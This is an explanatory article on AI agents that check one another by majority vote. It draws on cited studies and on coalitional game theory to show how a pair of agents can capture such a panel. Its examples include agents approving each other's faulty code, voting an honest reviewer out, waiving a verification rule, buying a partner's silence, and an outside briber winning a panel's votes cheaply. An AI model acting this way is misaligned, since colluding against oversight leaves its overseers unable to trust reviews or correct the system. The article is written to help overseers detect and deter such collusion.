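# Coalitions among AI agents that oversee one another by majority vote

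## How AI agents oversee one another by majority vote

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing and running code, searching the web, or exchanging messages with other agents. The work of such agents has to be checked, and other AI agents increasingly do the checking. A panel is a set of agents whose votes combine into one verdict. In one common arrangement, each agent on the panel judges the same piece of work and votes, and the majority decides. The overseer is the person or organisation that sets up the panel and relies on its verdicts.

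Two agents form a majority on a panel of three, so any two that side together can decide every verdict, regardless of how the third votes. Researchers study whether AI agents form such coalitions, when doing so would benefit them, and whether the overseer would notice.

### Why agents check agents, and why they vote

The main reason to have AI agents check one another's work is volume. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested committees of models that review AI-written database queries. They note that software teams ship large numbers of small changes, while expert reviewers are scarce and expensive, and waiting for review slows everyone down. An automated first check would let human reviewers focus on the minority of cases that need them. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, report that leading developers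 increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including for safety evaluations, and warn that human operators may struggle to verify that oversight.

A single AI judge has biases. According to *Who judges the judges?* (2026), for example, it may favour its own output, score an answer differently depending on where it appears in the list, or reward a particular style. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga and colleagues (2024) proposed pooling the scores of several smaller models from different families. Their panel tracked human judgement more closely than a single large judge did, at about a seventh of the cost.

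Simple arithmetic makes the vote look better still. Suppose three judges each reach the right verdict 90% of the time and err independently. The majority goes wrong only when at least two of them err on the same case, which happens with probability

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028.$$

A majority vote among three judges lowers the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. It also prevents one corrupt judge from deciding the outcome alone, as long as the other two are honest and competent.

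Both benefits depend on the judges being independent. When judges make the same mistakes, the panel loses much of the first benefit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models together provided about as much information as two independent votes. When judges coordinate, the panel can lose the second benefit entirely.

### Three formats

In a fixed trio, the same three agents take turns as author and judge. One agent submits work, the voters read it and approve or reject it, and the votes are counted before the next agent's work comes up. Since every judge will soon be an author again, each has some reason to care how the others vote.

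The overseer has to choose whether all three models vote or only the two that did not write the work. Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-as-Peers*, ran a larger version in which twelve models scored every answer and the ranking ignored the scores that models gave themselves. Most models rated their own answers higher than their peers did. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions with known correct answers, peer scores correlated with accuracy at 0.90 and self-scores at only 0.54. Ullah and Serwadda tested committees both with and without the author, because a company may well use the same model as author and committee member.

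When a panel grades work that none of its members submitted, each judge scores the item separately and a fixed rule combines the scores. The item can be a single answer or a whole record of conduct. In *ProofAgent Harness* (2026), the judges read the complete transcript of an agent's session after it ends, because replies that look harmless one by one can add up to a breach of policy. If their scores on a measure differ too much, the judges see one another's reasoning and vote again. The combining rule doesn't have to be a majority. The committees in *Vibe Coding on Trial* accept a query only when every member calls it correct, because accepting a bad query is worse than sending a good one to a human, and a majority vote can amplify a bias that the members share.

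When an agent comes under suspicion, the system picks a jury from among the other agents to decide that case. The jurors vote on a sanction, then return to their own work. Google DeepMind built a society of this kind, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026). It had 100 agents working on 71 mathematical conjectures, and its sanctions included retracting a fraudulent proof and expelling the agent responsible. Because expulsion removes a voter, a coalition has more to gain from controlling the juries. A dishonest coalition of about half the agents captured the juries in this society.

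### A multi-model panel in operation

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, describes in detail a group of models that looks for faulty steps in the long chains of reasoning that language models write while solving a problem. The paper calls the group a jury, but the same models judge every case, so it belongs with the panels that grade outside work.

Each juror first reads the problem, the numbered steps and the final answer, then returns a list of defects. For each defect, it names the step, explains the mistake, rates the severity and quotes the evidence. Jurors don't see one another's lists at this stage, so they can't anchor on them.

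The system then merges the lists in one of two ways. In consolidation, one model receives the original material and all the lists, then writes a final verdict. In deliberation, a moderator calls on the jurors in turn to defend or concede their points, until they agree or stop producing new arguments. A defect stands if a majority endorses it, or if a juror raised it and nobody contested it. The moderator sees neither the problem nor the reasoning. Wang and colleagues worried that a moderator with opinions would act as a hidden extra juror, able to suppress dissent by never calling on the jurors who disagree.

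The system was tested on 200 competition-mathematics solutions in which humans had marked the faulty steps. Scores are in balanced F1, which has a maximum of 100 and combines the share of faulty steps that a judge catches with the share of sound steps that it doesn't flag. Five small and medium open-weight models (models anyone can download) reached 80.8 after deliberation, while the best of them scored 65.4 alone. A panel of five stronger models reached 84.4, barely above the 83.9 that its best member, gpt-5.4, scored alone.

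Wang and colleagues tested how many jurors a panel needs by removing them one at a time, always dropping the juror that had found the fewest faulty steps that all the others had missed. For three of their four panels, three jurors were enough to stay within 1.3 points of the full panel. The panel of small and medium models needed four, because it lost 1.1 points when it went from five jurors to four and 4.0 when it went to three.

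Three jurors were enough for panels that pooled and argued over their findings, but this doesn't mean that three are enough for panels that only vote. When Wang and colleagues replaced the discussion with a majority vote on each step, scores fell by roughly 9 to 26 points, because jurors seldom flagged exactly the same steps. The jurors also had nothing to gain from any particular verdict, so the result concerns how many honest jurors it takes to find errors, not how many it takes to stop two dishonest ones.

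Trios are tempting because they can score higher for less money. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b scored 82.3 and cost \$12.35 over the whole test, while a single pass by Anthropic's opus-4.6 scored 73.7 and cost \$79.13.

### Two ways to misuse two votes

For example, three agents, A, B and C, might write code for the same project and review one another's changes. All three vote on each change, and two votes are enough to approve or reject it.

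Suppose agent A submits a code change that skips a required safety check, and votes for it. B notices the missing check but votes for the change too. C votes against it, and the change passes two to one. The next day B submits an equally poor change, and A votes for it in return.

A and B can also abuse their majority in the opposite way, by voting down a sound change that C submits. If the overseer ranks or replaces agents by how often their work passes, C will eventually lose its seat, which removes the only vote against the first abuse. This second abuse is probably harder to catch, because rejecting good code doesn't cause a later failure that could expose it, as approving bad code may.

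*When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) describes a simulated conference where researchers are both authors and reviewers. Some belong to informal alliances of five. A reviewer can report its honest score, give an ally's paper the top score, or lower a rival's score by two levels. Each dishonest score has a 1% chance of being audited, and the penalty is a two-round suspension.

Removing the author's vote affects one of the two abuses more than the other. It also leaves only two voters, so the overseer needs a rule for ties.

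| Who votes | A's faulty change (B for, C against) | C's sound change (A and B against) |
|---|---|---|
| All three agents | Approved, 2–1 | Rejected, 2–1 |
| The two non-authors; the overseer settles ties | Tied, 1–1; the overseer decides | Rejected, 2–0 |
| The two non-authors; a tie means rejection | Rejected | Rejected, 2–0 |
| The two non-authors; a tie means approval | Approved | Rejected, 2–0 |

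Excluding the author from the vote stops A and B from passing each other's bad work on their own, provided a tie does not count as approval. It does not protect C, because A and B can reject whatever C writes under all of these rules.

### Coalition, collusion and plain agreement

A coalition is two or more agents that coordinate their votes or actions to reach an outcome they prefer. Collusion is coordination by a coalition against the purpose that the overseer set for the group. A coalition can easily form without collusion. For example, if A and B discuss C's change, find a real security hole in it and agree to reject the change, they have formed a coalition and done what the overseer wanted.

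In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) define collusion more broadly, as "unwanted cooperation between AI systems". In economics and law, the term usually means secretive cooperation at somebody else's expense, typically in breach of a law or rule. They argue that this sense fits AI badly because it can be hard to ascribe an intent to collude to a simple trading algorithm, and existing law may not cover what AI systems do together. The legal and economic distinction between explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, where they do not, may also blur for agents that communicate in ways unlike ours. The broader definition also covers agents that were never rivals but share a goal that nobody wanted them to have. It does not specify who has to find the cooperation unwanted, though for a panel the natural answer is the overseer.

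Hammond and colleagues point out that many promising approaches to AI safety, including those in which AI helps to oversee AI, rely on systems not cooperating with one another.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) describes an experiment in which two agents check each other's work, and each may accept only after reading the other's complete log. The logs run to thousands of characters, but the agents can send each other only 200 characters at a time over two rounds. They can therefore follow the rule only by rejecting, though accepting usually brings a higher reward. Some pairs agree in their chat to waive the rule. In others, one agent privately relaxes it and no agreement appears. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive whenever both agents accept. That is debatable for the pairs without an agreement, since two agents can break the same rule for the same reward without coordinating.

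A vote count cannot settle such questions, because the same tally can have different causes. When A and B both reject C's change, it may be faulty and both may have seen why, which is honest agreement. The change may instead be sound, and A and B may have misread it in the same way because they are copies of one model. Such shared error can occur without any messages between them. Or they may have already decided to reject the change whatever it contained.

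One way to tell collusion from a shared blind spot is to resubmit C's rejected code under B's name. Colluders should now approve it, while judges with a shared blind spot should reject it again. This test can mislead, because a bias about names can look like collusion. Margalit and colleagues found that merely showing the models' names raised some agents' scores and lowered others'.

### What kinds of evidence exist

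*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) calls an agent responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point in the procedure, it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. A procedure has "k-oversight" if every harmful outcome has at least k responsible agents. 2-oversight guards against a single rogue agent, and guarding against k colluding agents requires (k+1)-oversight.

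If A, B and C vote in that order on a harmful change and A and B both approve it, C can no longer stop it. B could not have guaranteed a rejection because C might have cast the second approval, and A could not have because B and C might both have approved. By this definition no agent is responsible, so a three-way majority vote fails to provide even one-oversight. If approval required all three votes, each agent could have blocked the change alone. These results are exact, but they don't show whether real models tend to collude.

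In controlled experiments, researchers place actual models in a small, artificial setting and change one thing at a time. Cahyono saves a pair's history once both agents have accepted unverified work twice, then resumes it with the reward stopped, one agent's memory wiped, or the channel repaired. This provides good evidence about causes within the setting, but not about how often the same behaviour would occur in a company's code review.

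In simulated societies, like the one at Google DeepMind, many agents run together long enough for proofs, sanctions and expulsions to build on one another. These simulations can show how much damage a coalition of a given size does under a given jury system. If the experimenters planted the coalition, the simulation is not evidence that one would have formed on its own.

Testing a collusion detector requires groups whose colluders are already known. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) creates such groups by instructing some members to push through one of two options in a vote. The colluders share a private channel that the monitor cannot see. The test also includes innocent groups that resemble guilty ones, such as groups whose agents coordinate honestly in private or refuse an instruction to collude. This measures how well a detector distinguishes staged collusion from innocent behavior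 that looks similar. Collusion that arises without instruction may leave different signs, and one test in the study comes closer to that case by training the goal into the models instead of stating it.

Studies of human panels, such as courts and committees, can draw on long records of decisions with real stakes. But unlike AI agents, human judges can't be copies of one another, and their memories can't be erased to rerun a case. Findings about people can suggest what to look for in a panel of AI agents, but they have to be tested on the agents themselves.

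## What coalitional game theory says about three voters

Two members of a panel of three can control it only as long as they vote together. Coalitional game theory covers this kind of problem. It is a branch of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its models include only how much each group of players could secure for itself, and leave out who speaks or votes first.

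A game in coalitional form consists of a set of players, N, and a function v that gives every group S of players a number, v(S). This number is the group's worth, the total payoff its members can obtain by acting together. Game theorists call any group of players a coalition, even if it has only one member, and call N the grand coalition. In the standard version of the theory, a coalition's members can divide its worth however they like, as if it were money.

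The lecture notes *Coalitional games* introduce worth through the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. Each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so without a contract both end up with 1. If they could sign an enforceable contract, they could secure a total of 4 and split it as they pleased. Each player alone therefore has a worth of 1, and the pair has a worth of 4. The pair's worth depends on the contract, and AI agents on a panel may have nothing like one.

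### The majority game and its empty core

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern analysed the three-person majority game in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the book that founded the field. In their version, each player names one of the other two. If two players name each other, each wins half a unit, and the third player loses one unit. Rescaled so that a player alone gets nothing and the prize is 1, the game is

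$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ has at least two members} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose agents A, B and C share 90 hours of computing time a day and decide the split by majority vote. Any two of them can vote themselves all 90 hours. One agent alone can't secure any, and a coalition of all three can secure no more than a coalition of two.

The core is the set of divisions that no group of players could improve on by acting alone. A division gives A, B and C the shares x_A, x_B and x_C. To be in the core, it must give every coalition at least as much in total as that coalition is worth. In the majority game, each of the three pairs must get at least 1:

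$$x_A + x_B \ge 1, \qquad x_A + x_C \ge 1, \qquad x_B + x_C \ge 1.$$

Each share appears twice in these conditions, so adding them gives

$$2(x_A + x_B + x_C) \ge 3.$$

The shares would have to add up to at least 3/2, but the prize is 1, so no division meets all three conditions and the core is empty. For any split of the computing time, two of the agents could vote themselves a larger combined share.

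An agent that gets nothing can always tempt one of the others away, as in this sequence of offers:

| Offer | A's hours | B's hours | C's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B begin with an equal split | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| C offers B 50 hours and keeps 40 | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| A offers C 50 hours and keeps 40 | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| B offers A an equal split | 45 | 45 | 0 |

Both members of each new pair get more than they had before, but the third offer returns everyone to their original shares. Splitting the hours equally among all three isn't stable either, because any two agents could drop the third and raise their own shares from 30 hours to 45.

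An empty core is only weak reassurance for an overseer who fears a lasting coalition. A better offer always exists, but the voters may not make it or accept it. *Coalitional games* suggests that the core may suit economic problems better than political ones, and gives this game as the reason.

### Stable sets and the Shapley value

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed a different kind of solution, the stable set. One division dominates another if some coalition can impose it and every member of that coalition gets more from it than from the other. A stable set is a collection of divisions in which no division dominates another, and each division outside the set is dominated by at least one inside it.

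The majority game has one stable set that treats the three players alike:

$$\left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0\right), \quad \left(\tfrac12, 0, \tfrac12\right), \quad \left(0, \tfrac12, \tfrac12\right).$$

Moving from one of these divisions to another makes only one player better off, and one player can't make that move alone. In any other division of the whole prize, at least two players get less than half, so those two can do better by splitting the prize equally between themselves.

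The stable set gives B a reason to turn down C's offer of 50 hours. If B accepts, A has nothing and C has 40 hours, so A and C would both gain by forming a pair and taking 45 each. B would then lose everything in an attempt to gain five hours. A partner that expects this will probably keep its half and stay in the pair. The theory predicts how two players will divide the prize, but not which two will pair up.

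Other stable sets divide the prize less equally. In one of them, C always gets nothing, while A and B may split the prize in any way. C can try to lure B away by offering 50 hours and keeping 40. But A can then win B back by offering 60 hours and keeping 30, because A and B can share the 40 hours C would have kept. Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted a stable set as an accepted standard of behaviour, which holds as long as the players expect one another to follow it. Under the same voting rule, the agents could therefore form shifting pairs or a permanent pair that shuts out the third agent.

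The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, measures how much a player's membership matters on average. Imagine that the players join a coalition one at a time, in random order. The player whose arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one is pivotal. A player's Shapley value is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal. (In games with other payoffs, it is the average amount that the player adds on arrival.)

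In the majority game, the second player to arrive is always pivotal. Three players can arrive in six orders, and each player comes second in two of them, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. A player's average share across the three divisions in the symmetric stable set is also 1/3, though none of those divisions gives any player a third.

### One agent with a veto

A veto player is a voter without whom no coalition can win. Suppose A has a veto, so that a proposal needs A's vote and at least one other. The winning coalitions are then A and B, A and C, and all three together. B and C can no longer win without A.

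The core now contains exactly one division, (1, 0, 0), in which A takes the whole prize. A and B together must get at least 1, which leaves nothing for C, and A and C together must also get at least 1, which leaves nothing for B. B and C get nothing because each can undercut the other. If B asks A for 10 hours in return for its vote, C can offer its own vote for five hours, and B can then lower its request to two.

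The Shapley values are less extreme:

| Order of arrival | Pivotal agent |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A is pivotal in four of the six orders, B in one and C in one, so the values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. *Coalitional games* uses the example to show a weakness of the core. The core gives A everything, which seems odd because A can't win alone. If B and C agreed to withhold their votes until A gave them a share, A couldn't win. The core doesn't account for this threat because B and C gain nothing while they withhold their votes.

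The connection between vetoes and stability is general. A simple game is one in which every coalition is worth either 0 or 1 and the grand coalition is worth 1. For a voting game of this kind, where extra supporters never turn a win into a loss, the core is non-empty if and only if there is a veto player. The proof is short in both directions:

- Suppose nobody has a veto. For any player, the others can then win without it, so a division in the core must give those others the whole prize and leave that player with nothing. This applies to every player, so everyone gets nothing, although the shares were supposed to add up to 1.
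- Suppose someone has a veto, and give that player the whole prize. Every winning coalition includes the veto player and so already has all there is to get. A losing coalition can't secure anything by leaving.

Raising the number of votes required can create veto players. *The Core*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the example of four parties that divide \$100 million by majority vote. With an ordinary majority, the core is empty. With an 80% majority, no proposal can pass without parties A and B, and any division of the full sum between those two is in the core. On a panel of three, requiring unanimity makes every agent a veto player, so every complete division of the prize is in the core.

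A veto makes the outcome stable but not necessarily honest. If the veto player is one of the agents competing for computing time, the overseer has replaced a contest among three agents with rule by one of them. This does not apply if a human overseer holds the veto and wants none of the computing time.

### Coalitions that would purge their own members

So far the agents have only divided a prize, but a coalition may also be able to remove the third agent permanently. A and B could do this to C by repeatedly rejecting its code until the overseer replaces it. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) models this problem with juntas and ruling parties in mind. In the model, members of a ruling group can't make binding promises, and any part of the group with enough power can purge the rest. The survivors share the benefits in proportion to their power, so each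 of them gets more after a purge.

A purge is therefore dangerous for the weaker members of the group that carries it out, because they may be next. A coalition is self-enforcing if, after it takes power, no winning part of it would want to purge the rest. This definition is recursive, because a part will go ahead with a purge only if it would be self-enforcing too. The reasoning starts from a single ruler, who is always self-enforcing.

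Suppose three agents have voting weights of 3, 4 and 5, and a majority of the total weight decides. Any two can outvote the third. But consider what happens next:

| Pair that takes power | Total weight | Who can then purge whom |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 7 | 4 has a majority and can purge 3 |
| 3 and 5 | 8 | 5 has a majority and can purge 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 9 | 5 has a majority and can purge 4 |

If any two agents purged the third, the weaker of the two would be purged next. If the weaker agent foresees this, it refuses to join, and all three stay. Strength doesn't always protect an agent, however. If a fourth agent with a weight of 10 is added, the original three can outvote it by 12 to 10. They can do so safely because no two of them would then purge the third. The fourth agent can't save itself by recruiting one or two of the others, because it would outweigh its partners and could purge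 them afterward.

Three equal votes give the opposite result to weights of 3, 4 and 5. After A and B remove C, each has one of the two remaining votes, which isn't a majority. Neither can purge the other, so each can join the purge of C without risk of being purged next. A pair is therefore most secure after removing the third agent when each agent has one vote, as on an ordinary panel.

This security depends on an exact tie. With weights of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, any two agents can still outvote the third, but once they removed it, the heavier of the two would have a majority alone. The lighter one should therefore refuse, and the three stay together. A rule that settles ties in favour of the longest-serving agent would have the same effect. In principle, an overseer could discourage a purge with a tiny inequality that almost never changes an ordinary verdict.

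The argument has a serious weakness when the overseer replaces purged agents. Suppose the agents with weights of 4 and 5 remove the agent with 3, and the overseer installs another agent with a weight of 3 before the next vote. The strongest agent again holds only 5 of the 12 votes, so it can't purge its partner alone. The threat of that purge kept the original three together, and without it the pair can remove one newcomer after another.

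### When the third agent has nothing to offer

Agents can outbid one another only if they have a prize they can divide, such as computing time, a bonus or a limited number of approvals. A single verdict on a code change can't be divided, because the panel either approves the change or rejects it. If A and B prefer approval, approval wins and no majority wants to reverse it, so the cycle of offers can't begin unless the agents bring in something else to trade.

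The difference is largest when two agents share a goal. Suppose A and B both want a particular change to pass, and neither cares who gets the credit. If it passes, each receives the full payoff of 1 rather than a share of it, so C can't offer A more. A and B therefore avoid the conflict over shares that makes the majority game unstable.

In a mixed case, A and B divide a prize of 1, and each also gains an amount g from a shared goal that they can achieve only by staying together. If they split the prize equally, each has 1/2 + g. Without the shared goal, C could break up the pair by offering either of them more than 1/2. But C can offer at most the whole prize, 1, and would then keep nothing, so no offer from C can separate them once g reaches 1/2.

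Copies of one model don't necessarily share a goal in this sense. If two copies each want their own code approved, their goals have the same description but are different, like those of two people who each want to win the same race. They may have to bargain, and C can compete for their votes. If both copies want the same project to ship, whoever writes it, they have no reason to bargain. An overseer therefore has to know what the agents want, not just that they are the same model, to judge whether outbidding would protect a panel.

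Outbidding also needs a promise that the agents can keep. If the panel votes directly on how to divide computing time, C's offer to B takes effect with the vote, so B doesn't have to trust C. But if C asks B to reject A's change today in return for a favour tomorrow, B has to vote first and hope that C repays it. If nothing enforces C's promise, B may prefer to stay with A.

The same lack of enforcement weakens A and B's own coalition whenever it depends on traded favours. In the code-review example, B approves A's faulty change a day before A has to return the favour, so A could back out. A coalition built on a shared goal doesn't have this weakness, because each partner already wants to vote that way. The lack of enforcement is thus more likely to stop vote trading than to stop a shared-goal coalition, which is the kind C can't outbid. Penalties and the risk of exposure can change the payoffs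 in either case, but the majority game leaves them out.

### Language models that choose their groups

A hedonic game is a better model for agents that care about their partners and have no prize to divide. Each agent ranks the groups it could join based only on who else is in them. If A and B each rank the pair AB first, they form it, and C can't break it up.

Hedonic games can still produce cycles. Suppose A prefers B to C as a partner, B prefers C to A, and C prefers A to B. All three prefer being in either possible pair to being alone or in a group of three. If A and B pair up, B leaves A for C, then C leaves B for A, and then A leaves C for B, which starts the cycle again. This can't happen when two agents are each other's first choice, but an overseer can't assume that a group is stable just because there is nothing to divide.

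*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applied hedonic games to language models. The experiment used six agents, two each from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all 2024 models that are far weaker than current ones. The agents had to form groups to answer questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge or logic. In each round, every agent compared its current group with the alternatives and stated whether it preferred to move. The process stopped when no agent did, or after 30 rounds.

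A grouping is Nash-stable if no single agent would prefer to switch groups or go off alone. Guo and colleagues ran 400 trials of each method of having models choose groups. When they simply asked the models for their preferences, 41.8% of trials ended in a Nash-stable grouping. General step-by-step reasoning raised this to 58.4%. A prompt that led the models through each group's skills, gaps, likely performance and coordination costs raised it to 73.2%.

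These percentages are hard to interpret because the study calculated each group's value from a formula instead of measuring how well the group answered questions. The formula takes the highest score among the group's members on each of the three skills, averages those three scores, and subtracts a coordination penalty of 0.15 times the group's size to the power 1.3. Each member's payoff is an equal share of the result.

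The skill scores came from 100 questions on each of three benchmarks, with three runs per model. Guo and colleagues call the scores "relative estimates" calibrated to their task, and warn that they aren't official benchmark results. They also tuned the coordination cost to reduce prediction error. These are acceptable choices in a model, but the resulting values are more assumptions about the agents than measurements of them.

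The formula also undermines the main result. With the published scores, every agent gets at least 0.51 by staying alone, while each member of the best available pair gets only about 0.19. Even in a pair with perfect scores in all three skills, each member would get about 0.32. By the study's own values, no agent should ever join a group, and the only Nash-stable outcome is six agents working separately. Yet the reported groups had 2.1 members on average.

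The apparent contradiction arises because Guo and colleagues checked stability by asking the models again whether they wanted to move, not by comparing the values from the formula. The 73.2% is the share of trials in which the models answered that they were content to stay, which doesn't show that they had found the groups that served them best. One of the assumptions behind the study's theorems also fails on the published numbers. It requires that when an agent values two groups differently, the two values differ by a clear margin, and the paper reports a minimum gap of 0.082. But the formula gives the first GPT-4 agent values only about 0.003 apart for pairing with the other GPT-4 agent and for pairing with the first Claude agent.

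The experiment also differs quite a bit from a panel under threat. Nobody was excluded from a prize, no agent could make another an offer, and the analysis assumed that agents reported their preferences truthfully. The experiment can't show whether a language model would accept C's 50 hours.

The study by Guo and colleagues does measure how consistently the models held their preferences. When they repeated the same comparison, the consistency score was 0.64 for the direct question and 0.86 for the guided prompt, and stable groupings were more common where consistency was higher. The majority game assumes that A has fixed preferences and leaves B only for a better offer, but a model that answers the same question differently the second time may leave without any offer.

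## When two agents gain by siding against a third

If an overseer might catch them, two agents that could win every vote may still do better by voting honestly.

Suppose A and B agree to reject C's sound code change. If the false verdict stands, each of them gains g. With probability q the overseer exposes the pact, and each partner then loses L and gains nothing. An agent that votes honestly earns h. The pact pays when

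$$(1-q)g - qL > h, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad q < \frac{g-h}{g+L}.$$

In this example, each partner in a pact gains g = 10 if the pact goes undetected, loses L = 40 if the overseer exposes it, and would get h = 3 by staying honest. If the overseer exposes a pact with probability q, the pact is worth 10 − 50q to each partner on average. That is more than 3 only if q is below 0.14, so honesty is the better choice when the overseer exposes more than about one pact in seven.

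Doubling the reward for honest votes works about as well here as doubling the penalty. Raising h to 6 lowers the threshold to 0.08, and raising L to 80 lowers it to about 0.078. Rare audits, however, require much larger penalties. At the 1% audit rate in *When Reviews Gate Access*, with the same g and h, the penalty for exposure would have to exceed 690, or 69 times the gain.

L is the hardest number to estimate for an AI agent. People who lose their jobs lose an income, but a model may have no stake in what happens after the overseer replaces it. If the threat of replacement doesn't change the model's choices, L is effectively zero, and the agents gain from the pact at any q below 0.7. Researchers could estimate L by varying the penalty and measuring how often the model still colludes.

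This kind of pact requires little trust between A and B. C votes honestly, so the false verdict passes only if both A and B vote for it. If B breaks the agreement, the honest verdict passes and B gets only h. As long as the pact gives each partner more than h, neither has a reason to back out unless the overseer provides one.

### Paying an agent to report its partner

At q = 0.1, the pact is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 to each partner, 2 more than honest voting. Suppose the overseer pays a partner that reports the pact and proves it. If the payment replaces the partner's other earnings, it must exceed 5 to make reporting the better choice. If the partner also collects the usual 3 for an honest vote, the payment only needs to exceed 2.

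The reward can deter the pact even if nobody ever claims it. If A reports, B loses 40 instead of earning 5. When B thinks A will report with probability p, B's expected payoff from the pact is 5 − 45p, which is less than 3 once p exceeds about 0.044. B will therefore stay out if it thinks there is a 5% chance that A will report.

All this depends on the overseer requiring proof. If it gave a reward of 6 for any accusation, an honest agent that earns 3 could double its income by inventing a pact. A and B could also accuse C together, and the overseer would hear two witnesses against one. Checking accusations removes the temptation if the checks are reasonably accurate. When a failed accusation earns nothing, a false one is worth less than 3 on average as long as the overseer upholds fewer than half of all false accusations.

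B might try to buy A's silence. B earns 5 if A stays silent and loses 40 if A reports, so B could offer A up to 45 on top of the 5 that A already expects. The overseer would have to pay A more than 50 to outbid B. But a reward that large would make it profitable for two honest agents to stage a pact and have one report the other. Two agents who stay honest earn 6 between them, while the fraud would earn them the reward minus 40, which is more than 6 whenever the reward is above 46.

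So if the partners can make reliable side payments, any reward large enough to break this pact would also tempt honest pairs to stage a pact to collect it. The same is true of any profitable pact. If the partners can't rely on each other's payments, a reward of 6 still works, because A could take B's money and report the pact anyway.

### Tirole's supervisor

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the economist Jean Tirole studied how people inside firms buy silence. His model has a principal who owns the firm, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who watches the agent. The agent may be more or less productive, and output depends on both productivity and effort. A productive agent can therefore make little effort and blame the low output on bad luck. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the agent's productivity and can hide it from the principal, but can't forge it.

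Proof of high productivity costs the agent the extra pay it could otherwise get for the same effort. The agent will pay up to that amount, Δ, for a report that nothing turned up. If the supervisor earns s₁ for handing over the proof and s₀ for reporting nothing, collusion doesn't pay when

$$s_1 - s_0 \ge \Delta.$$

This is the collusion-proofness condition for the case in which the supervisor has proof. Tirole showed that a principal looking for the best contract need only consider those that leave the supervisor and agent nothing to gain from a secret deal, because the principal can build whatever a foreseeable deal would achieve into the contract directly.

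Suppose A finds a serious fault in B's code, and approval is worth 8 to B. B would give up to 8 for A's silence, so A must earn at least 8 more for documenting the fault than for staying silent. The overseer can raise that reward or make each approval worth less to B. A smaller reward works if B can offer only favours that are worth less to A than what B gives up to provide them. If they are worth half as much, a reward of 4 is enough.

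The assumption that the supervisor can't forge evidence fits some review tasks better than others. A failing test that the overseer can rerun is hard to fake, but a written opinion that the code is "unsafe" is easy to invent.

A supervisor can also take a bribe before it finds anything. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to agents who pay the supervisor to stop monitoring. They found that the principal can ignore this risk when monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply. On a panel, a judge could collude this way by agreeing not to read its partner's code closely. The judge would then have no evidence to suppress, so a search for hidden evidence would find nothing.

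*Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) argues that giving middle managers more discretion, rather than stricter rules, can prevent them from colluding with workers. The argument assumes that collusion reduces the organisation's surplus and that one side knows something the other doesn't.

### Buying a committee cheaply

The briber may also be someone without a vote, such as an agent whose code the panel is reviewing. Dal Bó (2004), in *Bribing Voters*, showed that bribing three judges can cost almost nothing, even less than bribing one.

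Suppose a bad change would cost each of three judges 10 if it passed, and approval takes two votes. The briber promises each judge 1 for voting yes, plus another 10 if that vote turns out to be decisive. One judge's payoffs are then as follows:

| How the other two vote | Payoff from voting no | Payoff from voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | 0 | 1 |
| One yes, one no | 0 | 1 |
| Both yes | −10 | −9 |

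Voting yes leaves a judge better off by 1 in every row, so all three judges vote yes and the change passes. No single vote was decisive, so the briber never owes the extra 10. It pays 3 in total, and could have promised each judge any smaller positive amount instead of 1. Each judge ends up with −9, but each would have had 0 if all three had refused.

A single judge with full control would have demanded at least 10. Bribing the panel costs less because each judge has so little control over the result. This scheme works on a committee of any size and under any majority rule short of unanimity. Under unanimity, each yes vote is decisive, and the same offer would cost the briber 33.

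Talking doesn't help the judges, because each still does better by voting yes, whatever the others promise to do. A contract among them could help, for example by making anyone who votes yes pay the others. In this case, a coalition of judges would protect the overseer.

The briber has to be able to tell which votes were decisive and reward them differently, which Dal Bó (2007), the published version of the paper, identifies as a key condition. If nobody outside the panel can verify individual votes, the briber can pay only according to the verdict. A judge whose vote might decide the matter then needs more than 10 to accept the bad change, and the briber needs two such judges, so the price rises from almost nothing to slightly over 20. It also rises to 20 if the briber sees the votes but can offer only a flat price for each yes. For votes to stay secret, the judges must also be unable to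 prove how they voted, which an agent could do by showing the briber its log. On a panel of three, a published tally of 3–0 also reveals every vote.

Dal Bó also considered voters who dislike casting a bad vote regardless of the outcome, for instance because their constituents will punish them for it. If a judge loses 4 just by casting a false yes, the smallest total bribe that succeeds rises from almost nothing to 12, because the briber now has to pay 4 for each of the three votes. The briber still avoids paying for the harm that the bad change does.

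These results assume that the briber keeps its promises and the judges calculate correctly. A model that doesn't work through the table may refuse the bribe out of habit or accept it for a worse reason.

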